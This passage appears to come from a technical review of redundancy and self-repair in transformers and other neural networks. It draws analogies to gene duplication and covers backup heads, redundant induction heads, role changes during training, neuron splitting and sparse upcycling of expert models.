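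The weights partly predict how strongly a unit will respond. For each unit, the team measured how closely the pattern the core writes into the residual stream matches the pattern the unit reads from it. Units with a closer match tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match predicts only how the slopes rank by size, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it may partly reflect the unit's general influence.

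The team also checked whether normalization could produce the response. Many of these units switched from opposition to support at larger doses, which rescaling can't cause because it multiplies every contribution by the same positive number. In the three units the team examined in detail, rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the change.

This figure is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent because the interventions differed. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with another natural value or an exaggerated one, which often made the residual stream grow, whereas deleting a component tends to shrink the stream. They say that their check doesn't carry over to deletions, where normalization remains a source of self-repair.

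The study also uses only one task and reads the answer at a single token. The team chose units whose most promoted or suppressed tokens include words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units. The chosen units may also account for only a small part of the total repair. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, the units the team highlights restored 6 to 11 percent of the margin that the intervention destroyed.

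In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the team could reach responded in proportion to the dose, and all seven were counterweights. Backup head 10.6 was not among them, so the case for a single explanation is weakest for backup heads, the kind that first drew attention to self-repair.

### Standing opposition and a spare part

McGrath and colleagues used two toy formulas to show how a later component could hide the loss of an earlier one. In the first, the later component always subtracts what the earlier one adds. In the second, the later component adds nothing while the earlier one works and supplies the missing amount when it fails. Both formulas can produce the same ablation result.

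The table compares partial versions of the two. In both, the main part adds 1 point to the logit of the correct answer. In one, an opposing part subtracts 70 percent of whatever the main part adds. In the other, a spare part adds nothing while the main part is present, but adds 0.7 if it is missing.

| | Opposing part | Spare part |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the intact model | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Damage from losing the main part | 0.3 | 0.3 |
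| Damage from losing the second part | −0.7 (the logit rises) | 0 |
| Damage from losing both | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Joint-loss interaction | 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 1.0 − 0.3 − 0 = 0.7 |

Self-repair and the joint-loss interaction are both 0.7 whether the second part is a spare or an opponent of the main part, so neither measure distinguishes the two cases. Comparing the loss of the main part with the loss of both does. Losing an opposing part as well adds no damage, because the model never had a second way of producing the answer, whereas losing a spare as well removes all the remaining ability to produce it. Only the spare therefore creates a dependency that single ablations fail to reveal. Losing the second part alone also has different effects, since removing an opponent makes the otherwise intact model more confident in the answer.

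By these criteria, GPT-2 small's negative heads behave like opponents and its backup name movers behave like spares. Removing the negative heads raises the logit difference, while removing the backup name movers does much more harm once the name movers are gone.

Ahmad and colleagues' proposed law doesn't separate the two either, because a unit can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the intact model. One neuron in Mistral-7B has own = +0.095 and γ = −0.093, so it contributes about 0.002 with the normal signal, 0.095 with no signal and 0.188 with the signal reversed. It acts like a spare part that comes into use gradually as the core fails. By the paper's fitted values, about ten of the 52 counterweights don't oppose the answer in the intact model. The results are good evidence that many units respond gradually, but weaker evidence that all of them opposed the answer before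 the core failed.

The two cores in Mistral-7B also seem to compensate for each other. At small doses, interfering with both cores produced a larger response in the later units than the sum of the responses to interfering with each one alone. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when they altered only one core, the other still carried part of the signal.

The genetic cases resemble backup components more than opposing ones. When a yeast cell loses one paralog and makes more of the other, it increases the supply of a protein that can do the lost one's job. An opposing component adds no such supply, so some of what researchers call self-repair is not redundancy in the geneticists' sense.

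### Why training leaves this structure

Models aren't ablated in normal use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce parts that compensate for an ablation. Dropout would give a reason, because it trains a network to work with parts missing, but the Pythia models and the Chinchilla model show self-repair without it. Dropout might still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small, and the weaker copy suppression in Pythia fits that idea. However, Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in other ways, including its use of separate weights for embedding tokens and computing logits.

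Instruction tuning is not the cause either. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiments on the base versions of the four models, which had not been instruction-tuned, and found the same responses in the same units. In the base versions of Qwen and Mistral, those units restored about a quarter of the destroyed margin, a larger share than after instruction tuning.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might produce its own form of dropout. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component while adjusting the weights, a network that can tolerate the failure will keep a lower loss. Even without outright failures, the weights are always slightly off because each step relies on a small sample of text, so training might favor arrangements in which an error in one component does little harm.

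Protection against failure is a weak explanation for why duplicate genes persist, because a spare copy helps only in the rare generation when the other copy fails. The explanation could be stronger for a network, whose weights change at every training step. But McGrath and colleagues offer it as a conjecture and did not measure how often training breaks a component.

Error tolerance is also a better explanation for spare parts than for opposing ones. In the toy example, the opposing part reduces the effect of an error in the main part by 70 percent, but it reduces the useful signal by the same proportion. A main part with a strength of 0.3 and no opposing part would give the same output. If errors grow in proportion to a part's strength, this simpler arrangement would be just as robust.

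A better candidate explanation for opposing parts is calibration, meaning how well the probabilities a model assigns match how often it is right. A language model's loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the model's first choice is right 90 percent of the time. If all other tokens are treated as a single alternative, the average loss is about 0.47 when the model gives its first choice a probability of 99 percent, and about 0.33 when it gives 90 percent. A component that holds back overconfident predictions therefore lowers the loss on ordinary text, whether or not other components ever fail.

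Head 10.7 fits this account. *Copy Suppression* reports that it makes GPT-2 small's predictions less certain and reduces the model's overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite. But the improvement in calibration could be a side effect, since the paper also suggests that the head may have formed to correct earlier heads that copy words too readily. Another explanation it considers is a possible tendency to repeat the current token too often in models that use the same weights for input and output tokens. That could help explain why the strongest negative heads the team found were in such models, but not why other models have negative heads.

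Self-repair may also be a by-product that arises without any training pressure for robustness. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads might then be able to do the same task. The first head to act would also write a signal that the task is complete, which would suppress later heads. If a researcher removes the first head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task.

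Two observations support this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the same input that the name movers receive, the backups began to copy names. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as though its contribution depended on whether the task was already done. An informal observation points the other way, since heads that perform basic operations, such as induction heads, did not seem to be repaired.

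These explanations make different predictions about training. If opposing heads form to correct indiscriminate copying, they should appear at about the same time as the heads that copy. If they form to limit overconfidence, then while they are forming they should most improve predictions on examples where the model had been nearly certain of a wrong word. *Copy Suppression* proposes both tests, which require checkpoints saved while the heads are forming.

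## Redundant attention heads during training

Attention heads with overlapping functions could stay redundant as training continues, shift a function from one head to another, or split it between them. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers have compared saved checkpoints or intervened during training.

### Several induction heads where one would do

Induction heads copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each token's residual stream. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again. The residual stream at B then contains the information that A came just before it. At the second A, the induction head uses this information to attend to B and raise B's logit.

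Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to form this circuit. Each example contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the images. The model had to give the matching label. There were 50 characters and five labels, and the labels were reassigned at random in every example, so the model could succeed only by looking back at the earlier images and labels.

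At first the model got about 50 percent right, because it had learned to pick one of the two labels in the example but not which one was correct. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. At the same time, all eight second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label to some degree, but head 3 did so first and most strongly.

In the finished network, removing any single head other than head 3 made almost no difference, and removing head 3 lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points. The team then tested second-layer heads alone, with the others removed. Head 3 reached about 98 percent, roughly the same as the other seven heads together, and several other heads also did well. Someone who had only removed heads one at a time might therefore have concluded that seven of the eight did nothing for the task.

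Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive, meaning that their contributions to the output sum. Additive heads can look dispensable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose head 3 gives the correct label a lead of 5 logits over the wrong one, and the other seven heads together add another 5. With a lead of 10, the model gives the correct label a probability of 99.995 percent. Removing either head 3 or the other seven leaves a lead of 5 and a probability of 99.3 percent. Removing all eight lowers the probability to 50 percent.

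The joint-loss interaction in this example is large, although no head changes its output when another is missing. The eight real heads couldn't have responded to each other's removal, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. Only normalization could have offset some of the loss. These heads already overlap before any is removed, whereas the backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute more after the name movers are removed.

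### Switching heads off throughout training

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to test whether the network needed its extra heads to learn. They held selected activations at fixed values at every training step while the rest of the network continued to learn. Clamping is like breeding an animal that never had a particular gene, whereas ordinary ablation is like disabling the gene in an adult.

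They first trained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on from the start, repeating this for each head from the same initial weights. Every head learned to solve the task almost perfectly alone, but the sudden improvement came later than in the full network. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but weren't necessary to solve the task.

Head 3 also learned fastest alone, which may be why it became the strongest in the full network. The other heads did not follow this pattern. Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was the third slowest to learn alone, and the team suggests that head 3 helped it.

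The previous-token heads were redundant too. The first layer had three, and any one of them was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The previous-token heads and induction heads were connected many-to-many rather than in fixed pairs, so the network did not contain several complete copies of the circuit that could fail independently.

Clamping also helped to explain why the circuit forms so suddenly. Working with head 3 as the only induction head, the team identified three subcircuits:

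- the first layer's copying of information about the previous token;
- the matching of the current image to its earlier occurrence;
- the copying of the label to the output.

Each component is of little use without the others. If the output depends on a product *a·b·c* and all three factors are near zero, a small increase in any one of them barely lowers the loss, so progress is slow until the factors have grown and then accelerates. When the team fixed the first layer in its finished form, the transition took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they fixed everything except the copying of the label, the loss fell smoothly.

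This suggests that the surplus arises because every second-layer head can read the output of the previous-token heads once they exist, which leaves additional induction heads with less to learn. After the loss approaches zero, there is little gradient to remove the extra heads or give them other work. Because this network had only one task, its heads had nothing else to specialize in, so the experiment isn't a good test of whether heads in a language model would divide their work.

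### Heads that lose a role

Language models perform many tasks, and their heads do change roles. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four simple tasks as the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens. They analyzed circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and scored individual heads for known behaviors, such as copying a name to the output.

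In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head changed later. Successor heads recognize an item in a sequence, such as "Thursday", and promote the next one, "Friday". Head 5.9 lost this behavior toward the end of training, while head 11.0 showed more of it. The model's performance on the tasks that use these heads did not decline.

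The team then checked whether the model still completed the indirect-object task in the same way. They scored each step of the circuit by dividing the effect of ablating the heads known to perform that step by the effect of ablating every head that could have contributed. Name movers and copy-suppressing heads, which both favor the correct name in Pythia, scored above 70 percent. The other steps generally scored above 50 percent. None of the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters showed a dramatic shift after the circuit had formed.

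The overall algorithm therefore persisted while the heads that carried it out changed. This is the closest observation in a language model to neutral turnover, in which one gene copy takes over a function as the other loses it, without making the organism better or worse off. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance stable, but they left the mechanism to future work.

### What would count as drift

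A network in training has no population in which variants could drift, so the nearest equivalent to genetic drift would be a head losing its role because of the random order of the training text, at a time when the loss barely depends on whether that head keeps the role. Stable performance on a few tasks isn't enough to show that a head lost its role this way.

Researchers would first need evidence that head 4.6's name copying had become dispensable. They could take the checkpoint just before the head stopped copying names, remove that behavior and measure the loss on ordinary text. If the change in loss were too small to distinguish from the variation between training batches, it would be roughly comparable to a mutation whose effect on fitness is too small for selection to act on.

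They would also have to rule out the gradient as a systematic cause of the change. They could restart training from the same checkpoint several times, with the remaining text in a different order each time. If head 4.6 lost its role in every run, the gradient probably drove the change. If different heads lost the role in different runs, chance would be the better explanation. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every random seed of Pythia-14M. The time at which a role appears can therefore be consistent across seeds, but this doesn't show whether its later loss is also consistent.

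Head 4.6 may also have acquired another function that Tigges and colleagues did not measure, which would make the change more like neofunctionalization than neutral loss. Losing the ability to copy names could have been harmless from the start if another head could already do it. If the other head took over only afterward, the loss would have hurt performance until gradient descent compensated for it. Pythia's later checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so a quick takeover could happen between two of them.

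Circuits were less stable in small models than in larger ones. This resembles genetic drift, which has a stronger effect in small populations, but a model's parameter count doesn't correspond to population size.

### When the gradient drives heads apart

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová calculate why heads diverge in a simpler model, a single attention layer that has to find one meaningful token among tokens of pure noise. The meaningful token contains a signal, a combination of hidden directions that changes from one sequence to the next. Each head scores the tokens by how well they match its own search direction, and the layer outputs the unweighted average over all heads.

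In one version, the signal always contains a fixed direction and a second direction whose sign flips at random. All the heads first turn toward the fixed direction. In an example with two heads and 10,000-dimensional tokens, this takes about one unit of training time. The heads then remain nearly alike until about time 10, when one turns toward the positive second direction and the other toward the negative. This delay grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. If the signal has several directions of different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first.

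Two identical heads would receive identical updates and never separate. The split starts from small differences in the initial weights or in the random batches, which the gradient enlarges. The heads split because doing so lowers the training loss, though chance influences which head turns which way. A head that points toward one version of the signal can't also point toward its opposite, so this division of labor resembles escape from adaptive conflict more than subfunctionalization by neutral loss of functions.

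If too many heads have turned the same way, some may also switch later until the split is even, which lowers the loss further. Someone who saw only the checkpoints might mistake this for random turnover, so it is important to repeat the Pythia runs before calling the change in head 4.6 drift.

### The cost of surplus heads

Sagitova and colleagues also show that surplus heads can do lasting harm. The attention weights in a standard softmax head must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, the head still averages over irrelevant tokens, which adds noise to its output.

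Suppose a sequence has ten tokens. After exponentiation, head A gives the correct token a score of 100 and each of the others a score of 1, while head B has no useful information and gives all ten a score of 1. Head A puts 100/109, or 92 percent, of its weight on the correct token, and head B puts 10 percent there. Their average is 51 percent, so averaging in head B nearly halves the weight on the correct token.

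An alternative called Bayes-softmax normalizes the scores of all heads together. The correct token then gets (100 + 1) / (109 + 10), or 85 percent, because a head with low scores has little influence. Another variant, softmax-1, adds a constant to the denominator so that a head's weights can sum to less than one. A proof shows that standard softmax can't reach zero error if the signal can point in opposite directions, while softmax-1 can approach zero error when the signal is strong. Giving each head a fixed multiplier doesn't solve the problem, because a head that is useless for one sequence may be needed for the next.

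The harm from surplus heads depends on the model. Sagitova and colleagues contrast their result with earlier theory in which surplus heads become harmless in the limit. That theory covers in-context regression, where a model infers a numerical rule from examples in its input. The model Sagitova and colleagues study has one layer, no residual stream and no output weights that could place a head's noise where later layers ignore it. Their result shows that redundancy can do harm that training does not remove, but not how large the harm is in a language model.

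### How well one head can replace another

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measure redundancy by testing whether one head can stand in for another. They remove head *i* and record how much the model's output probabilities change. Then they multiply the output of head *j* by whatever factor best repairs the damage:

substitutability of *i* by *j* = 1 − (change that remains with *j* rescaled / change from removing *i*)

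If removing a head changes the output by 0.010 and the best rescaling of another head reduces this change to 0.008, the substitutability is 0.2. The researchers choose the scaling factor separately for each input, so the score measures how much of the change another head could offset when rescaled, not how much the network offsets without intervention.

The experiment involved training three GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and 124.44 million parameters each. The models differed only in how they divided each attention layer. The fourth column of the table gives the average share of the damage that the best available substitute could repair. The last column gives the same average when each head has only two possible substitutes.

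| Heads per layer | Size of each head | Validation loss | Damage repaired by the best substitute | Damage repaired by the better of two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 3.5707 | 20.1% | 14.1% |
| 12 | 64 | 3.5752 | 21.3% | 12.4% |
| 24 | 32 | 3.5780 | 25.8% | 13.7% |

The models with more heads were more redundant and performed slightly worse. Chen and colleagues warn that this link is associative rather than causal, because the number and size of the heads also affect what a model can easily learn. The first and last models differ in loss by only 0.2 percent, and the experiment compares just one model of each kind.

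The last column gives a further reason for caution. With 24 heads, each head has 23 possible substitutes, so the best of them will tend to be better even if a typical pair is no more alike. When the number of candidates is held at two, the increase disappears. Chen and colleagues count the additional candidates as a real feature of the larger set, which is reasonable if the question is whether a replacement exists, but the increase is not evidence that the heads became more similar.

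They also followed a vision transformer through 100 epochs (passes through the training data). At three layers, they compared the pattern of substitutability among the heads with the final pattern, where a similarity of 1 means no difference. In layer 11, the similarity was 0.61 at epoch 25, fell to 0.24 at epoch 50 and rose to 0.79 at epoch 75. The layers also settled at different rates. At epoch 75, the similarity was 0.84 in layer 3 but only 0.43 in layer 7.

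Validation performance improved steadily while these relations changed, much as the Pythia models' performance held steady while their heads changed roles. But this was a single run, and similarity to the final pattern doesn't show whether a change was useful. In the first epochs, removing a head had almost no effect on the output, so there was hardly any damage for other heads to repair. The low substitutability in those epochs therefore doesn't mean that the heads began as independent specialists.

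The best substitute for a head also depended on the input. In a test with 32 images and five candidates for each head, the candidate that was most often the best substitute was best for only about 31 percent of the images. A head that backs up another on one kind of input may therefore not do so on another kind, which makes it easy to mistake variation between inputs for a stable division of labor.

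### Circuits that only look specialized

Finding one set of heads for common words and another for rare words suggests that the heads have divided the work. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this inference on the 75 copying circuits they extracted from the Pythia models. They call circuits that differ in structure but not in what they compute "phantom specialization".

This can happen because their search method starts with every connection between components and removes each one whose loss barely changes the output. If two connections carry the same information and the search removes the first, the second becomes essential and stays in the circuit. On slightly different inputs, the search may remove the second and keep the first. The two resulting circuits would differ even though the model had not changed.

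To check for real specialization, the team took the connections that the search had selected for only one group of tokens and added them to a core shared by all groups. If these connections were specialized, they should help mainly with their own group:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other groups / gain on the connections' own group

In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own group and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 percent. The lowest transfer efficiency among the five models was 81 percent. Only about 1 percent of these group-specific connections appeared in all three repeated searches, compared with 57 to 82 percent of the connections shared by all groups.

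The team also replaced the model's internal state for a token from one group with its state for a token from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94 percent of the time, about as often as when both tokens came from the same group. The shared core contained most of the induction heads in the larger models, so these models seem to copy common and rare tokens with the same mechanism.

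A negative result like this is convincing only if the method can detect a real division. The team therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy an answer from the prompt when given one cue, and recall an answer from a memorized table when given another. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other in these six models, and transfer efficiency averaged −0.06.

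The check compares connections between whole components, so it could miss specialization at particular token positions or in finer features within a head.

Structural differences between training checkpoints need the same check. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Tigges and colleagues did not test whether the structural changes they found made a functional difference. Some of the apparent turnover in circuit membership could therefore be an artifact of the circuit search. The evidence for heads 4.6 and 5.9 is stronger because Tigges and colleagues scored those heads' behavior directly.

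### The four tests

None of these studies meets all four tests of strict subfunctionalization. Chen and colleagues measured how well components could substitute for one another when tested, but did not trace how a particular job was divided among them, so the table omits their work.

| Case | Overlap | Loss | No gain | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in the two-layer network | Passes: several heads can do the task alone | Fails: no head is known to have given up part of the job | Untested | Fails: the network can lose any one head |
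| Heads that change roles in Pythia-160M | Probable: performance held when a head lost its role | Partial: single heads lost a role, but no pair is known to have lost different parts | Untested: the heads may have acquired other work | Untested for single heads |
| Heads in the softmax model | Passes: the heads first align with the same direction | Uncertain: the heads turn to different versions of the signal | Fails: the split lowers the loss | Probable: one head can't point both ways |
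| Copying circuits for common and rare tokens | Passes: circuits for one group work on the others | Fails: the search found no reliable division | Untested | Fails: neither group needs its own circuit |

The softmax model comes closest to a division of labor, but the gradient favors that split from the start. The change in the Pythia heads is the closest to neutral, but one head apparently replaced another, which is more like losing a spare gene copy than dividing a function between two copies.

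A direct test would begin at a checkpoint where two heads can each do the same two jobs. If each head later lost a different job, researchers could remove the heads one at a time to see whether the model now needed both. To see whether the split helped, they could clamp the two heads in their earlier, overlapping state while the rest of the network continued to train. If the clamped network reached the same loss as the original, the split probably gave no advantage.

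## Copying neurons and experts on purpose

Unlike ordinary training, some methods for enlarging a network duplicate a trained neuron or a whole MLP layer and then continue training. The copies start out identical, as paralogs do, and the researcher knows when the duplication happened and what the original part did. *EIGEN* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses the name "gene duplication" for a step that repeats successful blocks of layers in an automated search for network designs.

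### Two copies of one neuron

A common type of neuron computes a·ReLU(w·x), where *x* is its list of inputs, *w* is its list of incoming weights and *a* is its output weight. The neuron multiplies each input by the matching weight and adds the products, and ReLU replaces a negative sum with zero. If w = (3, 4) and a = 5, the input (1, 1) gives a sum of 7 and an output of 35.

Suppose two copies replace this neuron. Both keep the incoming weights (3, 4), and their positive output weights a₁ and a₂ add up to 5. Together they output 7a₁ + 7a₂ = 35, however the 5 is divided. The split doesn't change the output for any other input either, so every split computes the same function and has the same loss. The splits form a line in weight space along which the loss is flat.

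Most training also uses weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero and acts like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This penalty can be the same for two copies as for the single neuron, whose squared weights add up to 50. The copies' squared weights add up to more at first, but multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number can lower the sum without changing the neuron's output. The penalty is smallest when the output weight equals the length of the incoming weight vector. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so after this rescaling a copy that had output weight a₁ contributes 2 × a₁ × 5 to the sum, and the total is 2 × 5 × (a₁ + a₂) = 50 for every split.

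| Output weights | Output on (1, 1) | Sum of squared weights before rescaling | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (one neuron) | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 35 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 4 and 1 | 35 | 67 | 50 |

Neither the loss nor weight decay therefore favors one split over another, or one neuron over two.

### Why identical copies never part

Each training step uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. Suppose the minibatch is the single input (1, 1), and each extra unit of output would lower the loss by 0.1. The gradient on a copy's output weight is then −0.1 times its activation of 7, or −0.7. The gradient on each of its incoming weights is −0.1 times its output weight, or −0.25 if both output weights are 2.5. Both copies get the same gradients, so they remain identical after the step. The same holds for every later minibatch, so they stay identical throughout training.

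Splitting the output weights unevenly doesn't necessarily make the copies separate. If the output weights are 4 and 1 before rescaling, the larger copy's weights and gradients are all twice the smaller copy's afterward. Under plain gradient descent, both copies therefore change by the same percentage and keep pointing in the same direction. Without the rescaling, the incoming weights start equal but get unequal gradients, so the copies separate. Uneven copies also separate under Adam, which adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradient. Exactly equal copies stay together in all these cases.

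Mutation works differently because it strikes each gene copy independently, so the first mutation already makes the two copies different. Training is random too, but both neurons process the same random minibatch. It is as if every mutation hit both genes at the same position. The neutral losses in the duplication–degeneration–complementation model could not begin under these conditions, so something has to treat the copies differently:

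- **Dropout** sometimes lets one copy learn while the other is off.
- **Added noise** makes the copies slightly different at the moment of duplication.
- **Partial re-initialization** replaces some of a copy's weights with new random numbers.
- **Routing** sends different inputs to different copies.

In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) used the even split to widen image classifiers. Their method copies a neuron's incoming weights and divides its outgoing weights by the number of copies, so the larger network performs as well as the smaller one from the start. They recommend adding a little noise to every copy except the first, unless the training method already includes dropout or something similar.

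They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They took a network in which most layers had about 30 percent of the standard number of weights and widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached roughly its final accuracy after 3 million minibatches. A network of the same size that started from random weights needed about 2 million more and reached the same final accuracy. If the copies had stayed identical, the widened network could have computed only what the small one could, so the equal final accuracy is indirect evidence that the copies came to compute different things.

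### A range of neutral differences

Even after noise has made two ReLU copies slightly different, the difference may not affect the loss. As long as both are active on the same training inputs, their total output depends only on the combined weights a₁w₁ + a₂w₂. Suppose both copies have an output weight of 2.5, and their incoming weights are (4, 4) and (2, 4). The combined weights are (15, 20), the same as 5 × (3, 4). On the input (1, 1), the copies output 20 and 15, which again add up to 35.

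The range ends where an input activates one copy but not the other. On the input (−1.5, 1), the original neuron's sum is −0.5, so it outputs zero. The copies' sums are −2 and 1, so the second copy outputs 2.5. The difference between the copies can raise or lower the loss only on inputs like this.

Weight decay opposes divergence throughout, even though divergence within this range doesn't affect the loss. After rescaling, the squared weights of these two copies add up to 50.6 instead of 50, because the copies no longer point in the same direction. Training with weight decay therefore tends to remove small differences that don't lower the loss.

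### When splitting a neuron lowers the loss

Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, worked out when two copies of any smooth neuron would do better than one. Their method first trains the network until changing its weights no longer helps. It then considers replacing a neuron with two copies, each with half the output weight, and moving their weights a small distance ε in opposite directions, *v* and −*v*. The resulting change in the loss is approximately:

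change in loss ≈ (ε²/2) · vᵀSv

The splitting matrix *S* is the average over the data of the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's output, multiplied by the curvature of that output with respect to the neuron's weights. If *S* has a negative eigenvalue, splitting the neuron along some direction *v* lowers the loss. The best direction is the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue λ, and splitting along it changes the loss by ε²λ/2. If all the eigenvalues are positive, every small split raises the loss.

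For example, a neuron with a single weight θ might output (θ − *x*)² on an input *x*. The data consist of two inputs, +1 and −1, both with a target output of 1.5.

| Arrangement | Output on +1 | Output on −1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron at θ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| One neuron at θ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.280 |
| Two half-strength copies at θ = 0.1 and −0.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.240 |

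A single neuron can't improve by moving, because it loses more on one input than it gains on the other. Two copies can improve on both inputs by moving in opposite directions. The slope of the squared error at an output of 1 is −1 and the curvature of the neuron's output is 2, so *S* is −2. The formula predicts a change of 0.1² × (−2)/2 = −0.01, which is very close to the actual change.

When copies differ only by a little noise, gradient descent enlarges the difference if *S* is negative and shrinks it if *S* is positive. In the example, a target of 0.5 instead of 1.5 would make *S* positive, and the same split would raise the error from 0.250 to 0.260. For ReLU neurons whose training inputs all lie away from the threshold, *S* is zero at the point where training has stalled, so small differences between copies are neutral.

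*Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) points out that this method can stop while the loss is still high, because no neuron has a useful split left. The paper therefore also allows copies with negative output weights. In the example with the target of 0.5, one copy with weight 2 could stay at θ = 0 while two copies, each with weight −½, moved to 0.1 and −0.1. The total output would be 0.99 on both inputs, and the error would fall to 0.240.

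In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, each neuron stored an image resembling a handwritten digit. Neurons with blurry images tended to split first, and their copies stored clearer ones. This resembles escape from adaptive conflict, since a neuron that had been a compromise between several shapes became two that each matched a shape better.

The method also produced a spoken-keyword detector that was 95.36 percent accurate with about 283,000 weights, compared with 94.85 percent and 414,000 weights for the best earlier design. On image classification, however, the grown networks did as well or better when Liu and colleagues retrained them from random weights. The splits had found a good number of neurons for each layer, but the weights inherited from the original neurons gave no lasting advantage.

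### Redundant copies, and neurons that die

Sakai and Hotta (2024) write in *Growing Deep Neural Network Considering with Similarity between Neurons* that duplicated neurons tend to keep detecting the same features. Their method penalizes similarity between the incoming weights of neurons in the same layer. On two small image datasets, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points in networks grown by splitting neurons, but by only 0.2 to 0.4 points in networks grown by adding random neurons.

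We would expect the larger gain if copies are more redundant than new neurons. But Sakai and Hotta tried up to 30 lengths for the penalty phase and reported the one with the highest accuracy, so part of each gain may come from that choice.

A redundant gene copy can disappear, and *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (Jin and Li, 2026) describes a program that similarly removes little-used neurons. The program distributes each layer's fixed budget among its neurons according to how much the next layer uses them. Neurons with a large share divide and those with a very small share die. The program repeats this every 100 training steps without using the loss.

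A new neuron's incoming weights are an equal blend of a noisy copy of its parent's incoming weights and a random draw. It takes one quarter of the parent's outgoing weights, and the parent keeps the rest.

Jin and Li applied this to small networks trained on five kinds of content and then used on a narrower range. With Adam, the networks ended 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than ones that continued ordinary training, and needed 24 to 60 percent of the computation. The gain disappeared when the same numbers of neurons died and divided but were chosen at random. With plain gradient descent, the method saved computation, but the networks lost rarely used knowledge.

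Because the networks shrank overall, the result is better evidence about which neurons a network can lose than about what the copies become. The process resembles selection more than drift, since a neuron's survival depends on how much other neurons use its output.

### Copying a whole MLP

A mixture-of-experts model has several MLPs, called experts, in place of one MLP in some or all of its layers. For each token, a small router scores the experts, and only the few with the best scores process it. The model can therefore store much more without doing much more computation per token.

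Sparse upcycling builds a mixture-of-experts model from an ordinary, or dense, model. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) took half of the MLP layers and replaced each with 32 experts, all exact copies of the original MLP. The router started with random weights. This expanded a language model from 248 million weights to 2 billion.

When the experts are identical and the routing weights for each token add up to one, the output is the same whichever experts process the token. If each expert would output 10, then weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 10, and so does any other choice of weights or experts. The prediction loss therefore doesn't depend on which experts the router picks, much as it doesn't depend on how a neuron is split. But each expert learns only from the tokens it receives, and the random router sends different tokens to different experts. The copies therefore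 begin to diverge at the first training step, and which expert moves in which direction is random.

The upcycled models improved faster than dense models that continued training. To gain about one percentage point on an ImageNet test, one image model needed 58 percent extra training time if it stayed dense and 13 percent if it was upcycled. After about 50 percent extra training, upcycled language models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than their dense counterparts on a set of language-understanding tasks.

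The advantage over a mixture-of-experts language model trained from random weights was temporary. That model caught up after using about 120 percent of the computation that the original dense model needed. Komatsuzaki and colleagues attribute its faster progress partly to its larger learning rate and partly to experts that could develop independently from the start.

Adding a little noise to the copied experts had almost no effect in these tests, and adding a lot made the models worse. Experts that started with random weights did worse than copies at first but eventually matched them.

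*OLMoE* (2024) also compares an upcycled model with one trained from random weights, and suggests that the weights of a well-trained dense model may already suit that model so well that little further exploration is possible. The team decided against upcycling for its own model.

### Re-initializing half of each copy

Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, tried to keep the knowledge in the copies while making them more different. They copied each MLP into eight experts. In each expert, they replaced all the incoming and outgoing weights of a random half of the neurons with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the originals. They then trained the model as usual, with two experts processing each token.

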